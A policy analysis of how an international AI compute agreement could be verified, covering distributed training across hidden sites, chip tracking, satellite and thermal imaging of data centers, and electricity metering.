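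In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing power than the leading models. These internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading runs, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade, mainly because it doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips. A government with its own chip factories does not have that problem, so the small size of internet runs is weak evidence about what a state could do.

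### What splitting a run would cost

Scher and Thiergart give 30% as an example of how much their 20 sites might increase costs, and say a state would easily accept that. The actual increase depends mostly on the links between sites. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen training by at most 5%.

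With slower links, the sites have to work alone for longer, which lowers the model's quality. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, training across 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute as training in one data center, so the 100-day run would take 180 days. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a large model, because Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that the penalty shrinks as models grow. Rahman estimates that training costs about three times as much when a developer uses ordinary internet connections and keeps every cluster at or below 16 H100e. That figure relies on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, so it is uncertain for larger networks.

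A factor of two or three would deter a company that could legally build one large site. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) credits a gigawatt-scale cluster for Meta's latest models. But companies are running out of places with enough power. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that link such clusters across regions. A state that wanted to hide a training run would therefore use methods that companies are already developing for their own reasons.

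*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so a government could control it only by controlling all computing. This supports Scher and Thiergart's view that a verifier should look for the chips rather than for one enormous building. Some critics conclude that no limit on computing power can work, but that goes too far for the 20-site case, which still needs 100,000 specialized chips.

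### Why inspectors would be looking for chips anyway

Scher and Thiergart point out that if an agreement required states to declare every data center above 5 megawatts, the list would contain hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors who got inside would have to check whether a site had AI chips and what the chips were being used for. Tracking the chips from the start would avoid many of these visits.

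They support this with a 2024 Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80% of data center power went to uses other than AI. AI's share has almost certainly grown since, but if its electricity use had tripled from a 20% share while everything else stayed the same, it would now account for 43% of the total. The number of buildings matters more to inspectors than the share of power. A one-gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as more than 150 sites of 6 megawatts, so AI could take most of the power while most data centers still had few or no AI chips. A verifier would have to rule out these look-alike sites, which resemble AI data centers from outside, one by one.

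Chips are still the right thing to track when a state makes its own, but they are harder to recognize. Scher and Thiergart define an AI chip by the criteria in US export controls, which cover its performance, both overall and relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. A state could make a chip for its own use without advertising it or publishing its performance.

The chips' own location reports also become less trustworthy. To prove where it is, a chip answers messages from servers at known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. The chip signs each answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracts the key can give false answers from another device, and a state that manufactures the chip might copy the key during production. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems for verification features built into chips.

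### A narrow supply chain inside a rival's borders

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants needed to make AI chips, and say that many forms of verification work only if a state cannot make chips in secret. A domestic supply chain could have just as few plants. China's advanced production is concentrated in SMIC and the network of factories linked to Huawei, so inspectors would have few places to visit.

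Inspectors could enter China's foundries and packaging plants only with China's consent. If an agreement gives them continuous access to these plants, Scher and Thiergart's reasoning still holds for new chips, because watching a few factories is easier than searching thousands of buildings. Without that access, inspectors lose the main advantage of tracking chips, and small data centers are no easier to find.

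Rahman recommends a chip registry partly because distributed training wastes computing power, so a cheater needs more chips and has more to hide. To get around a good registry, a cheater would have to smuggle chips on a large scale or make its own. A company could hardly build a foundry, but a state with a domestic chip industry already has one. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups but only moderately effective against states.

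Export controls can keep the supply chain narrow. Scher and Thiergart suggest strengthening them but acknowledge that wider controls could speed up China's own chip production.

### Why smaller sites matter more each year

Chips do more work per watt each year, and better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If computing power per watt grows by a factor *c* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, the power needed to reach a fixed level of capability after *t* years is:

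power needed = starting power ÷ (c × a)^t

Scher and Thiergart assume that chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so the power needed falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. These rates come from a period of open competition, and an agreement that restricted AI research might lower them. Rahman assumes that under MIRI's strict proposal, software would improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%. The hardware figure is for computing power per dollar, but the table below uses it as a rough substitute for computing power per watt. Both cases start with the 20-site network.

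| Years later | H100e needed, open competition | Megawatts | H100e needed, strict agreement | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 120 | 100,000 | 120 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 25 | 67,000 | 75 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 5 | 44,000 | 47 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1 | 30,000 | 30 |

At the faster rates, it would take just under two years before a single 6-megawatt site could do the work of all 20, and at the slower rates about six and a half years. An agreement that held back research would therefore keep its own verification workable for longer.

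Better algorithms do not make a fixed cap on operations easier to break. Only more efficient chips reduce the power required, and if efficiency improves 1.6 times a year, a run that needs 120 megawatts now would still need about 30 after three years. But better algorithms would allow much more capable models under the same cap, so the parties would probably have to lower it, and smaller sites would matter again. However, whoever has the most computing power also benefits from better algorithms. Scher and Thiergart call this the performance effect. If the parties care mainly about the best AI in the world at any time, rather than a fixed level of capability, very large sites remain the most important ones to watch.

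The same trend makes chip accounting harder. After three years at the faster rates, a state would need to hide only 3,700 H100e, or about 4,800 of Huawei's 910Cs. That is less than 1% of the gap between the lowest and highest outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 production. An outside count could not reveal so few missing chips, and even inspectors inside the factories would have to keep very accurate records.

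### The case for watching both

In their appendix, Scher and Thiergart conclude that an agreement should monitor both data center construction and chips. They think monitoring data centers alone may be enough when a government regulates its own companies, but not when another state is hiding data centers.

Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself. Three use hardware: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others use whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement, although satellites, unlike most of the hardware layers, do not need the rival's cooperation.

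A network of hidden sites also gives a verifier more chances to prove a violation than a single site does, because finding any one of them is enough. If each of 20 sites independently had a 5% chance of discovery, the verifier would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. At 10% per site, that chance would rise to 88%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a disguise that works at one site would probably work at the others. But the sites also share staff, suppliers and software, so one discovery could lead inspectors to the rest.

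MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies on these human connections. Besides the initial search for existing chips, it proposes whistleblower protections and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. It also tightens the threshold for registering a cluster to cover any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if its chips are slower. This change makes it harder to build a network out of sites that each stay within the rules. It would not affect a state with secret clusters of 5,000 chips, which are already far over the threshold, and Rahman considers whistleblower programs weak against states. To catch such a state, the verifier would still have to find the site or notice that the chips were missing.

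## Satellite and aerial images of data centers

Epoch AI began publishing its survey of large AI data centers in November 2025. By late November 2026, it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Most of the owners had little reason to hide their sites, so the survey shows what outsiders can learn under fairly easy conditions.

### From a picture to an estimate

Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, then looks for it in satellite or aerial images. For example, the New York Times alerted Epoch AI's analysts to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. The analysts searched images of Madison County, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. They occasionally find sites they weren't looking for. While searching an Ohio business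 park for part of Meta's Prometheus data center, they also found data centers belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

From above, the halls that hold the computers look like warehouses. Epoch AI distinguishes them by a combination of features on their roofs or around them: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Substations are harder to recognize in China, where they are often inside a building with only the cables visible.

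Once analysts know a data center's location, they follow its construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives dated notes on an eight-building campus in Texas. Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings in May 2024. By late June 2025, Building 1 had its chillers, which carry heat out of the building. An image from September 26 showed Building 1 complete, with cars parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Epoch AI took this as one sign that Building 1 was operating.

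The analysts also have to identify the cooling equipment and count it. At Abilene each unit is a long box with 24 fans, which they recognize as an air-cooled chiller. Epoch AI has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area are good predictors of how much heat it can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

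The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the chillers must also remove. Multiplying IT power by the facility overhead gives the site's total power.

Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some were based on cooling equipment and others on chip numbers or companies' own reports. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts, of which 103 megawatts is IT power. The eight buildings together have 824 megawatts of IT power. If they contain the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI expects, their computing capacity is about 1.02 million H100 equivalents.

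### How far off the estimates are

The cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Manufacturers' specifications show that the same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how its operator runs it, and satellite images don't show fan speed settings.

In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, its analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which equals about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion. The model was also nearly perfect in the one other case where Epoch AI had a known cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI could compare the model only with other estimates, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of those estimates.

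These checks slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference data. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is probably a better guide to the likely error at a new site.

An error of that size matters for a cap on individual sites. Suppose the limit is 35,000 H100s, which need about 50 megawatts of IT power, including the rest of the servers and the network. A site that the model estimates at 60 megawatts could easily be under the limit. If the model is as likely to be too high as too low, the estimate would have to reach about 70 megawatts before there was a 90% chance that the site was over the limit. The verifier would also have to know that the chips were H100s.

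Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's AI chips, but Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

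### How much the survey finds

| Date | Sites | Estimated share of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 27% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | about 96 | 46% (90% interval 30% to 79%) |

Press accounts have sometimes been unclear about what these percentages measure. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* correctly describes the 15% figure as a share of the computing power that chipmakers had delivered, but uses it to show that the map covers only a fraction of the world's data centers. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in global top 60*, attributes 27% of deployed computing power to a group of sites, some of which are still under construction.

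The original announcement, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), is clearer. It covered 13 large sites in the United States with about 2.5 million H100e, out of roughly 15 million that customers worldwide had received. That is closer to 17%, though both numbers are rounded. The December 2026 figure is a share of deployed capacity, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September figure as 44%. Since then the survey has added about ten sites, but its share has risen only two percentage points because the world's total keeps growing.

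Epoch AI covers 46% of AI computing power with fewer than 100 sites because this computing power is concentrated in very large data centers. Those sites are a tiny share of all data centers by number. SemiAnalysis tracks more than 6,000 of all kinds, including over 1,000 in China. Some of the computing power missing from Epoch AI's coverage is at sites that opened before 2024, most of which it deliberately leaves out.

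The wide interval makes it hard to say how much the survey has missed. For every 100 H100e at sites in the database, the central estimate implies another 117 elsewhere, and the ends of the interval imply 27 and 233.

The 46% figure also depends on chip sales, because Epoch AI divides the computing power at the sites it has found by a world total that it estimates from sales. Images alone can't provide that total. For Nvidia's chips, the total comes largely from published accounts, but for a state that makes its own chips, it would come from outsiders' production estimates, which are much weaker.

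Suppose analysts find Chinese data centers that hold 150,000 of the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. If Huawei made 200,000 that year, the lowest outside estimate, they have found 75% of the chips and 50,000 are missing. If it made 805,000, the highest estimate, they have found 19% and 655,000 are missing. Better images wouldn't show which estimate is right. Domestic production therefore makes it harder for a verifier to estimate how many chips it hasn't found, even if it can see data centers just as well as before.

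### Company claims checked against images

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which has long analyzed images of nuclear sites, tested what images add to public statements about two data centers. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates and identifies the equipment at a working one in Tennessee.

The Emirati site, in Ajman, belongs to the data center company Khazna, which planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. FAS compared Khazna's announcements with eight images taken between May 2024 and November 2025, six from Google Earth and two from Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. An image from the day before shows a clear site boundary and disturbed soil, which supports the announcement.

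A later announcement fits the images less well. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. That image doesn't disprove the claim by itself, since it was taken 18 days earlier. Images from May to August are stronger evidence against the claim, because they show the steel frame still going up. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company's opening date also slipped. In October 2024 it expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but six months later it gave December 2026 for the first phase.

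At the Tennessee site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, FAS used a high-resolution satellite image from October 2025, along with aerial photographs and utility documents. The satellite image showed three substations. The local utility had already said that one of them would supply 150 megawatts. Another was about the same size in the image, so FAS inferred that it would also supply about 150 megawatts, and the utility's plans confirmed this.

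Counting the gas turbines at Colossus took less inference. FAS reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from an airplane showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and the satellite image from October showed 12. This is the study's clearest case of an image revealing a violation. It worked because the rule limited large outdoor equipment, whereas analysts can't count chips as directly.

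The cooling equipment at Colossus gave a much less precise estimate. Epoch AI's calculations put the site at about 200 to 500 megawatts, which FAS considers consistent with the expected 300. The FAS author had also worked on Epoch AI's survey, so the Colossus case isn't an independent test of the method.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their electricity use. FAS accepts that images can't show the chips but thinks they can confirm construction progress and give a broad estimate of capacity. Its two cases support this more modest claim. They provide little evidence about secret sites, since FAS knew both locations in advance. FAS concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

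### What comes from images and what comes from paper

Epoch AI uses images and public records for different purposes in its estimates, and how much it relies on each depends on the country. The table compares Abilene with Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

| What analysts wanted to know | Stargate Abilene | Huawei Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | Images | Images and an official ceremony |
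| Amount of cooling equipment | Images | Images |
| First building in operation | Company statements and images | Images of moving fans |
| Chips installed | Company statements and estimates of who owns which chips | Estimates of Huawei's sales |
| How full the buildings are | Company statements | A reported occupancy rate for the area |

At Abilene, company statements often corrected or completed what the images showed. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished on March 24, 2026, but a month later Oracle, which owns the chips, implied in a post that only the first two buildings were working. In July, images showed roofs on Buildings 5 to 8, but not whether any of the four was in use. Oracle then told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, but this assumes that they took as long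 to finish as an earlier building, so a quarter of the campus's current capacity is a forecast.

In the United States, permits can provide information about data centers before they are built. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so developers usually need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. The application can also include blueprints and the owner's name. Estimates of a site's power based on permits can be wrong, because plans change and the newest large sites often have much less backup power than they would need to run at full load.

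In a country that publishes none of this, analysts who already know where a site is can still date its construction, measure its cooling equipment and sometimes tell whether it is running. But they lose most of the evidence about how many chips are inside and who uses them, as well as many of the leads that would help them find sites. They also lose aerial pictures, which provided some of the best evidence from Memphis and Abilene, because an airplane or drone can't legally fly over another state's data centers without its permission.

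### How well analysts have mapped China

Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's September 2026 survey were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that uses the same data, attributes the low count to the limits of open sources and warns against taking it to show where computing power is. By November, Epoch AI had published estimates for at least five sites in China.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Computing power (H100e) |
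|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 | 48,000 |
| Total | 875 | 337,000 |

ChinaTalk's central estimates imply that Chinese companies had about 1.8 million H100e in China, counting legal imports, domestic chips and smuggled ones. The five sites hold 19% of that, and the true share is probably lower because China has continued to add chips. China also has far more data centers than Epoch AI has mapped. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute's count of more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024. Hanso's *More than Meets the AI* (2025) gives a figure of 633 large data centers of all kinds in 2023.

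Commercial and academic researchers have longer lists. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) describe a database, sold by SemiAnalysis, that covers over 1,000 Chinese data centers with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. They also found that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. In *From Gigabytes to Gigatons*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compiled another inventory by location to study carbon emissions. A verifier could start with lists like these, but some of the data centers on them may contain no AI chips.

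Horinger is the best documented of the Chinese sites in overhead images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones with almost identical three-story buildings. In the northern zone, an image showed three cooling towers and a few small chillers on one roof and no visible cooling equipment on another. Roofs in the southern zone had much more cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings probably didn't hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. The remaining four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

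They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. Others show colored ghost images around the fans. These appear because a satellite camera records different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a slightly different place in each. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* reports snow in some fan openings at Alibaba's Zhangbei site in December 2025, which suggested that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted it.

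Even with good pictures, the estimate for Horinger depends on other evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers its estimate of the site's capacity by about a quarter because rack occupancy in the area is reportedly 76%, which satellite images cannot show. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from estimates of Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimate the total at 81,000 H100e, with 90% confidence that it is between 36,000 and 141,000.

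They consider the result plausible partly because it would account for only 11% of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold. This check uses the same sales estimates as the calculation, so it couldn't reveal chips that Huawei had made and never reported. A compute estimate can also change more from a new assumption about which chips a site uses than from a new image. The estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on November 6, 2026, while its power barely changed, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

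None of this tests how well analysts would find a secret Chinese site. Horinger's builders started with an official ceremony, and a local government announced progress on one of the buildings. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a public signing ceremony for that site too, although Epoch AI can only guess that ByteDance uses it. Bloomberg learned that local authorities had approved the construction of 39 more data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. A state that meant to break a compute limit could stop the ceremonies and keep the approvals secret.

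Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs broadly. They name only VNET's site and Wuhu as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger in computing power. A fully equipped one-gigawatt site, like the one Bloomberg's source attributed to Z.ai, would have far more computing power than any of the three. Either the search missed it, the site is still mostly empty, or the source was wrong.

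### Resolution, revisit time and cloud

Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites can show construction. Each pixel is ten meters wide, which is fine enough to see cleared land and large buildings but not a cooling fan. FAS recommends a resolution of 50 centimeters or better for identifying a data center's equipment. At that resolution, one of Omaha's 5.5-meter fans is 11 pixels wide. Fans on air-cooled chillers are commonly less than a meter wide, so analysts need a resolution of 30 centimeters or better to count them.

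Sentinel-2 passes over most places about every five days. Commercial satellites can photograph a site more often if someone pays, but budgets limit how many images independent researchers can buy. Epoch AI's estimates use seven high-resolution images of Horinger, four of VNET's site and only two of Zhangbei. A government with its own satellites could photograph sites far more often.

High-resolution images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, covering all of China once would cost about $144 million. It would be cheaper to look for newly cleared land in the free images and buy close-ups of the likely sites. Even at $3,000 each, 1,000 close-ups would cost $3 million. But this search would miss computers installed in existing buildings. FAS also regards automatic detection of data centers as mostly theoretical so far, since it would need many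 training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

Cloud is more likely to delay a search for data centers than to prevent it. If cloud covered a site on 70% of passes and each pass were independent, six passes in a month would still give an 88% chance of at least one clear view. Cloud can persist for weeks, especially in rainy regions, but a data center takes many months to build. Radar satellites can see through cloud, and FAS suggests studying how well they track data centers. Cloud is a bigger problem for brief clues such as water vapor or spinning fans, which are visible only in detailed images taken at the right moment.

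### How much warning construction gives

For large new sites, more than a year usually passes between the first clearing of land and the first working building.

| Site | Land clearing began | First building operating | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 |
| Huawei Horinger | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 |

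These dates are approximate, especially for VNET, where Epoch AI assumed that installing the computers took three months after builders finished the structure. Very large sites don't always take longer. Those in the original survey took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, though the 1-year figure is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt data centers in less than 12 months, partly by using prefabricated modules.

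A verifier gets much less warning that a building site will become an AI data center. In the first image of Ajman, from May 2024, FAS could see only storage units and two fenced construction yards, with no sign of computers. Cooling equipment is far stronger evidence, but it is installed late. At Abilene, chillers were in place about three months before Building 1 was fully operational, and at VNET's site they were visible five months before the first building opened.

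A verifier that photographed every large construction site in detail only twice a year could therefore see an unidentified shell one time and a working data center the next. With monthly pictures, it would probably recognize the site a few months before the computers started. If the operator began a 100-day training run as soon as they started, the verifier would have six to eight months after the chillers appeared to demand an explanation and, if necessary, stop the run.

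Converting an existing building gives even less notice. Epoch AI describes part of the work at Zhangbei as an upgrade with new chillers. A state that installed 5,000 chips in a disused factory wouldn't have to clear any land, and the first visible change might be a few new cooling units on the roof.

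## Heat and electricity use as measures of computing power

A converted factory may look almost unchanged from above, but the computers inside it still produce heat that has to be removed. Chips do no mechanical work, and the signals that leave a data center through its cables carry very little energy. Nearly all the electricity that goes in therefore comes out as heat, so a site that uses 100 megawatts of electricity gives off close to 100 megawatts of heat. A verifier that could measure the heat could estimate the site's power use, which limits how many chips can be running.

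Measuring the heat a site produces would improve on counting cooling units, which shows only how much heat the site could remove. Epoch AI reports that the large AI data centers in its survey typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site that is still filling up uses much less. Converting heat to power introduces error, and so does converting power to computing. The second error is likely to be larger if a state makes its own chips.

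### What a thermal camera can measure

A thermal camera records the infrared light that surfaces give off and converts it into temperatures. To get from a temperature to megawatts, an analyst also has to know how the heat leaves. For a site that cools its computers with air:

heat removed per second = mass of air per second × specific heat of air × rise in air temperature

Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) reports that air leaves data centers' cooling equipment 8°C to 14°C warmer than its surroundings. To remove 100 megawatts of heat, the fans would have to move about 13 tonnes of air a second at the low end of that range and 7 tonnes at the high end. An analyst who knew the exact air temperature would still have to guess how much air the fans were moving. The heat output of evaporative cooling towers is even harder to estimate, because evaporating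 water carries off heat with little rise in temperature.

Sunlight also heats the site. Khazna's planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman would cover 100,000 square meters, according to FAS, and the midday sun can deliver about 1,000 watts to each square meter. At noon, sunlight could therefore heat the site as much as its computers do at full load. Images taken at night avoid most of this problem, although concrete stays warm for hours after sunset.

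Until recently, thermal satellite images were also too coarse to be very useful. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 meters wide, so a whole data hall may fill only two or three of them. Friedland (2025) outlines a large data center in Atlanta on a Landsat 8 thermal image, but the image is too coarse to show individual cooling units. The British company SatVu has a thermal camera with pixels 3.5 meters wide.

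### Thermal images of single sites

In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to the company, heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* identifies the site as probably Riot Platforms' 700-megawatt mine. According to the article, the image most likely dates from 2023, because SatVu's only satellite at the time, HotSat-1, failed that December after six months in orbit.

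The image is promising but weak evidence that thermal imaging can show which parts of a site are running. SatVu did not name the mine or compare the image with the mine's electricity records, so outsiders can't check whether the parts that look dormant really were. FAS, which did the most careful public work on ordinary satellite images of data centers, still lists thermal images as a subject for future research.

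SatVu's own figures also suggest caution about exact temperatures. *HotSat Uncertainty Budget* (McMillan 2026), by a SatVu scientist, gives typical errors for HotSat-1 of about 2°C from uneven detector response, 2°C from the warmth of the telescope itself, and 2.5°C from uncertainty about how much light the telescope transmits. If these errors are independent, they combine to nearly 4°C, not counting error from the atmosphere. Much of the error raises or lowers all the temperatures in an image together, so an analyst can compare two roofs in the same image more reliably than measure the temperature of one, though a difference of only a degree or two would still mean little.

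SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026, and WMO's *HOTSAT-2* (2026) lists it as operational. It crosses the equator at noon local time, so half of its passes come around midnight, when the sun interferes least. The first images in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) showed energy sites in Cuba, India and Australia rather than data centers. SatVu says it photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced that the plant had started making products from domestic crude. A verifier would want the same kind of evidence about a data center whose operator claimed it was empty.

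Thick cloud blocks infrared light, so SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) goes too far in promising investors monitoring "regardless of weather". The same page gives the size of a scene as 16 square kilometers. Covering China once would take about 600,000 such scenes, so SatVu's camera is much better suited to checking suspected sites than to searching for unknown ones.

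Drones can get closer, if the other state permits the flight. SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* describes an inspection of a data center campus in Red Oak, Texas, where each building has a planned capacity of 52 megawatts. Four buildings looked complete, but thermal images showed only two of them running. An industry database still listed one of the running buildings as under construction, with a start date more than a month away. SynMax sells these inspections for $1,000 each and gives no independent confirmation of the result. The claim is still plausible, because a thermal camera can fairly easily distinguish a running building from a finished but idle one.

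The best independent measurements so far come from Arizona State University researchers, who mounted temperature sensors on several vehicles and drove them around four Phoenix data centers of 36 to 169 megawatts between June and October 2025. Air downwind averaged 0.7°C to 0.9°C warmer than air upwind, with a maximum difference of about 2.2°C. The researchers could detect the warming up to about 500 meters from the edge of a site. These results confirm that data centers measurably warm the air around them, but they also show that the signal fades quickly with distance, even around large sites that nobody is trying to hide.

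### The study of land temperatures around data centers

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026) estimates from NASA satellite data that land became about 2°C warmer after an AI data center opened, with some effect up to 10 kilometers away. If waste heat caused this, a verifier might be able to find hidden data centers with free satellite data.

The researchers began with a database of more than 11,000 data centers and kept 8,472 that were outside dense urban areas. After they removed problematic readings, they had 6,733 data points. The temperatures came from the MODIS instruments on two NASA satellites, on a grid of 500-meter squares covering 2004 to 2024. The researchers averaged the readings by month, removed seasonal effects, and calculated for each site:

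temperature rise = temperature in the month the site opened − average temperature over the previous five years

The temperature rise averaged 2.07°C and ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. The average barely changed with comparison periods of one to ten years. At a distance of 4.5 kilometers, the average rise was still about 1°C.

The measurements may be sound, but they don't show that computers caused the warming. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge 2026), an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, points out that most of the sites were small (around 10 to 20 megawatts) and older than the AI boom. Judge argues that concrete roofs and car parks alone could explain the rise. Uptime works for the industry, but the arithmetic supports this criticism. Spread over a 500-meter square, 15 megawatts is 60 watts per square meter, a small fraction of the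 heat from the midday sun. Most of it also rises into the air instead of warming the ground.

The writer Andy Masley makes a similar calculation for a 100-megawatt site. If all its heat went into the ground within 1.6 kilometers, each square meter would receive about 12.5 watts, less than the roughly 15 watts needed to keep the ground 1.5°C warmer, as the study found at that distance. Masley thinks only 2% to 5% of the heat would reach the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02°C to 0.05°C. New buildings explain the rise much more easily. If roofs and pavement are 20°C hotter than grass in sunshine, covering a tenth of a square with them raises its average temperature by 2°C.

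Masley can't explain why the temperature jumps in the month the data center opens, because the roofs and car parks should have been built before then. Waste heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators usually fill a data center with computers over months or years. Inaccurate opening dates would normally spread the jump over several months, not sharpen it. Even the smallest rise was above zero, which is also odd because ordinary weather should have left some sites cooler than their five-year average. Both the sudden jump and the absence of cooler sites may come from how the researchers filtered and averaged the data.

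The Phoenix measurements are further evidence that waste heat is not the main cause. Those sites were larger than most in the satellite study, yet their effect on the air was smaller and disappeared within about 500 meters.

Even if waste heat caused the whole rise, a verifier could not use it to detect a single site. Averaging 6,733 readings reduces random error by a factor of about 80. If the monthly temperature at a typical site varied by 2°C for unrelated reasons, the average over all the sites would be accurate to about 0.02°C, but a 2°C rise at any one of them would be within normal variation. The researchers also knew where every data center was and when it had opened. A verifier searching for undeclared sites would know neither, and would find similar warming wherever someone had built a warehouse on a field.

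### Evidence from the electricity supply

A verifier could also measure the electricity a data center uses, which would be more accurate than measuring heat. Utilities bill large customers using meters that are usually accurate to within about 1%. Daily or hourly readings would show when the data center started operating, how quickly it filled up and whether it shut down.

In China, state-owned companies hold these readings. State Grid serves most of the country, China Southern Power Grid serves the far south, and Inner Mongolia Power serves the area around Horinger and Ulanqab. The Chinese government could therefore easily check its own developers' electricity use. A foreign verifier could obtain the readings only through an agreement, a leak or espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the need for utilities' cooperation limits power monitoring between adversaries. Even if China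 supplied the readings under an agreement, the verifier would need a way to detect false ones, such as comparing them with thermal images or with its own meters inside the site.

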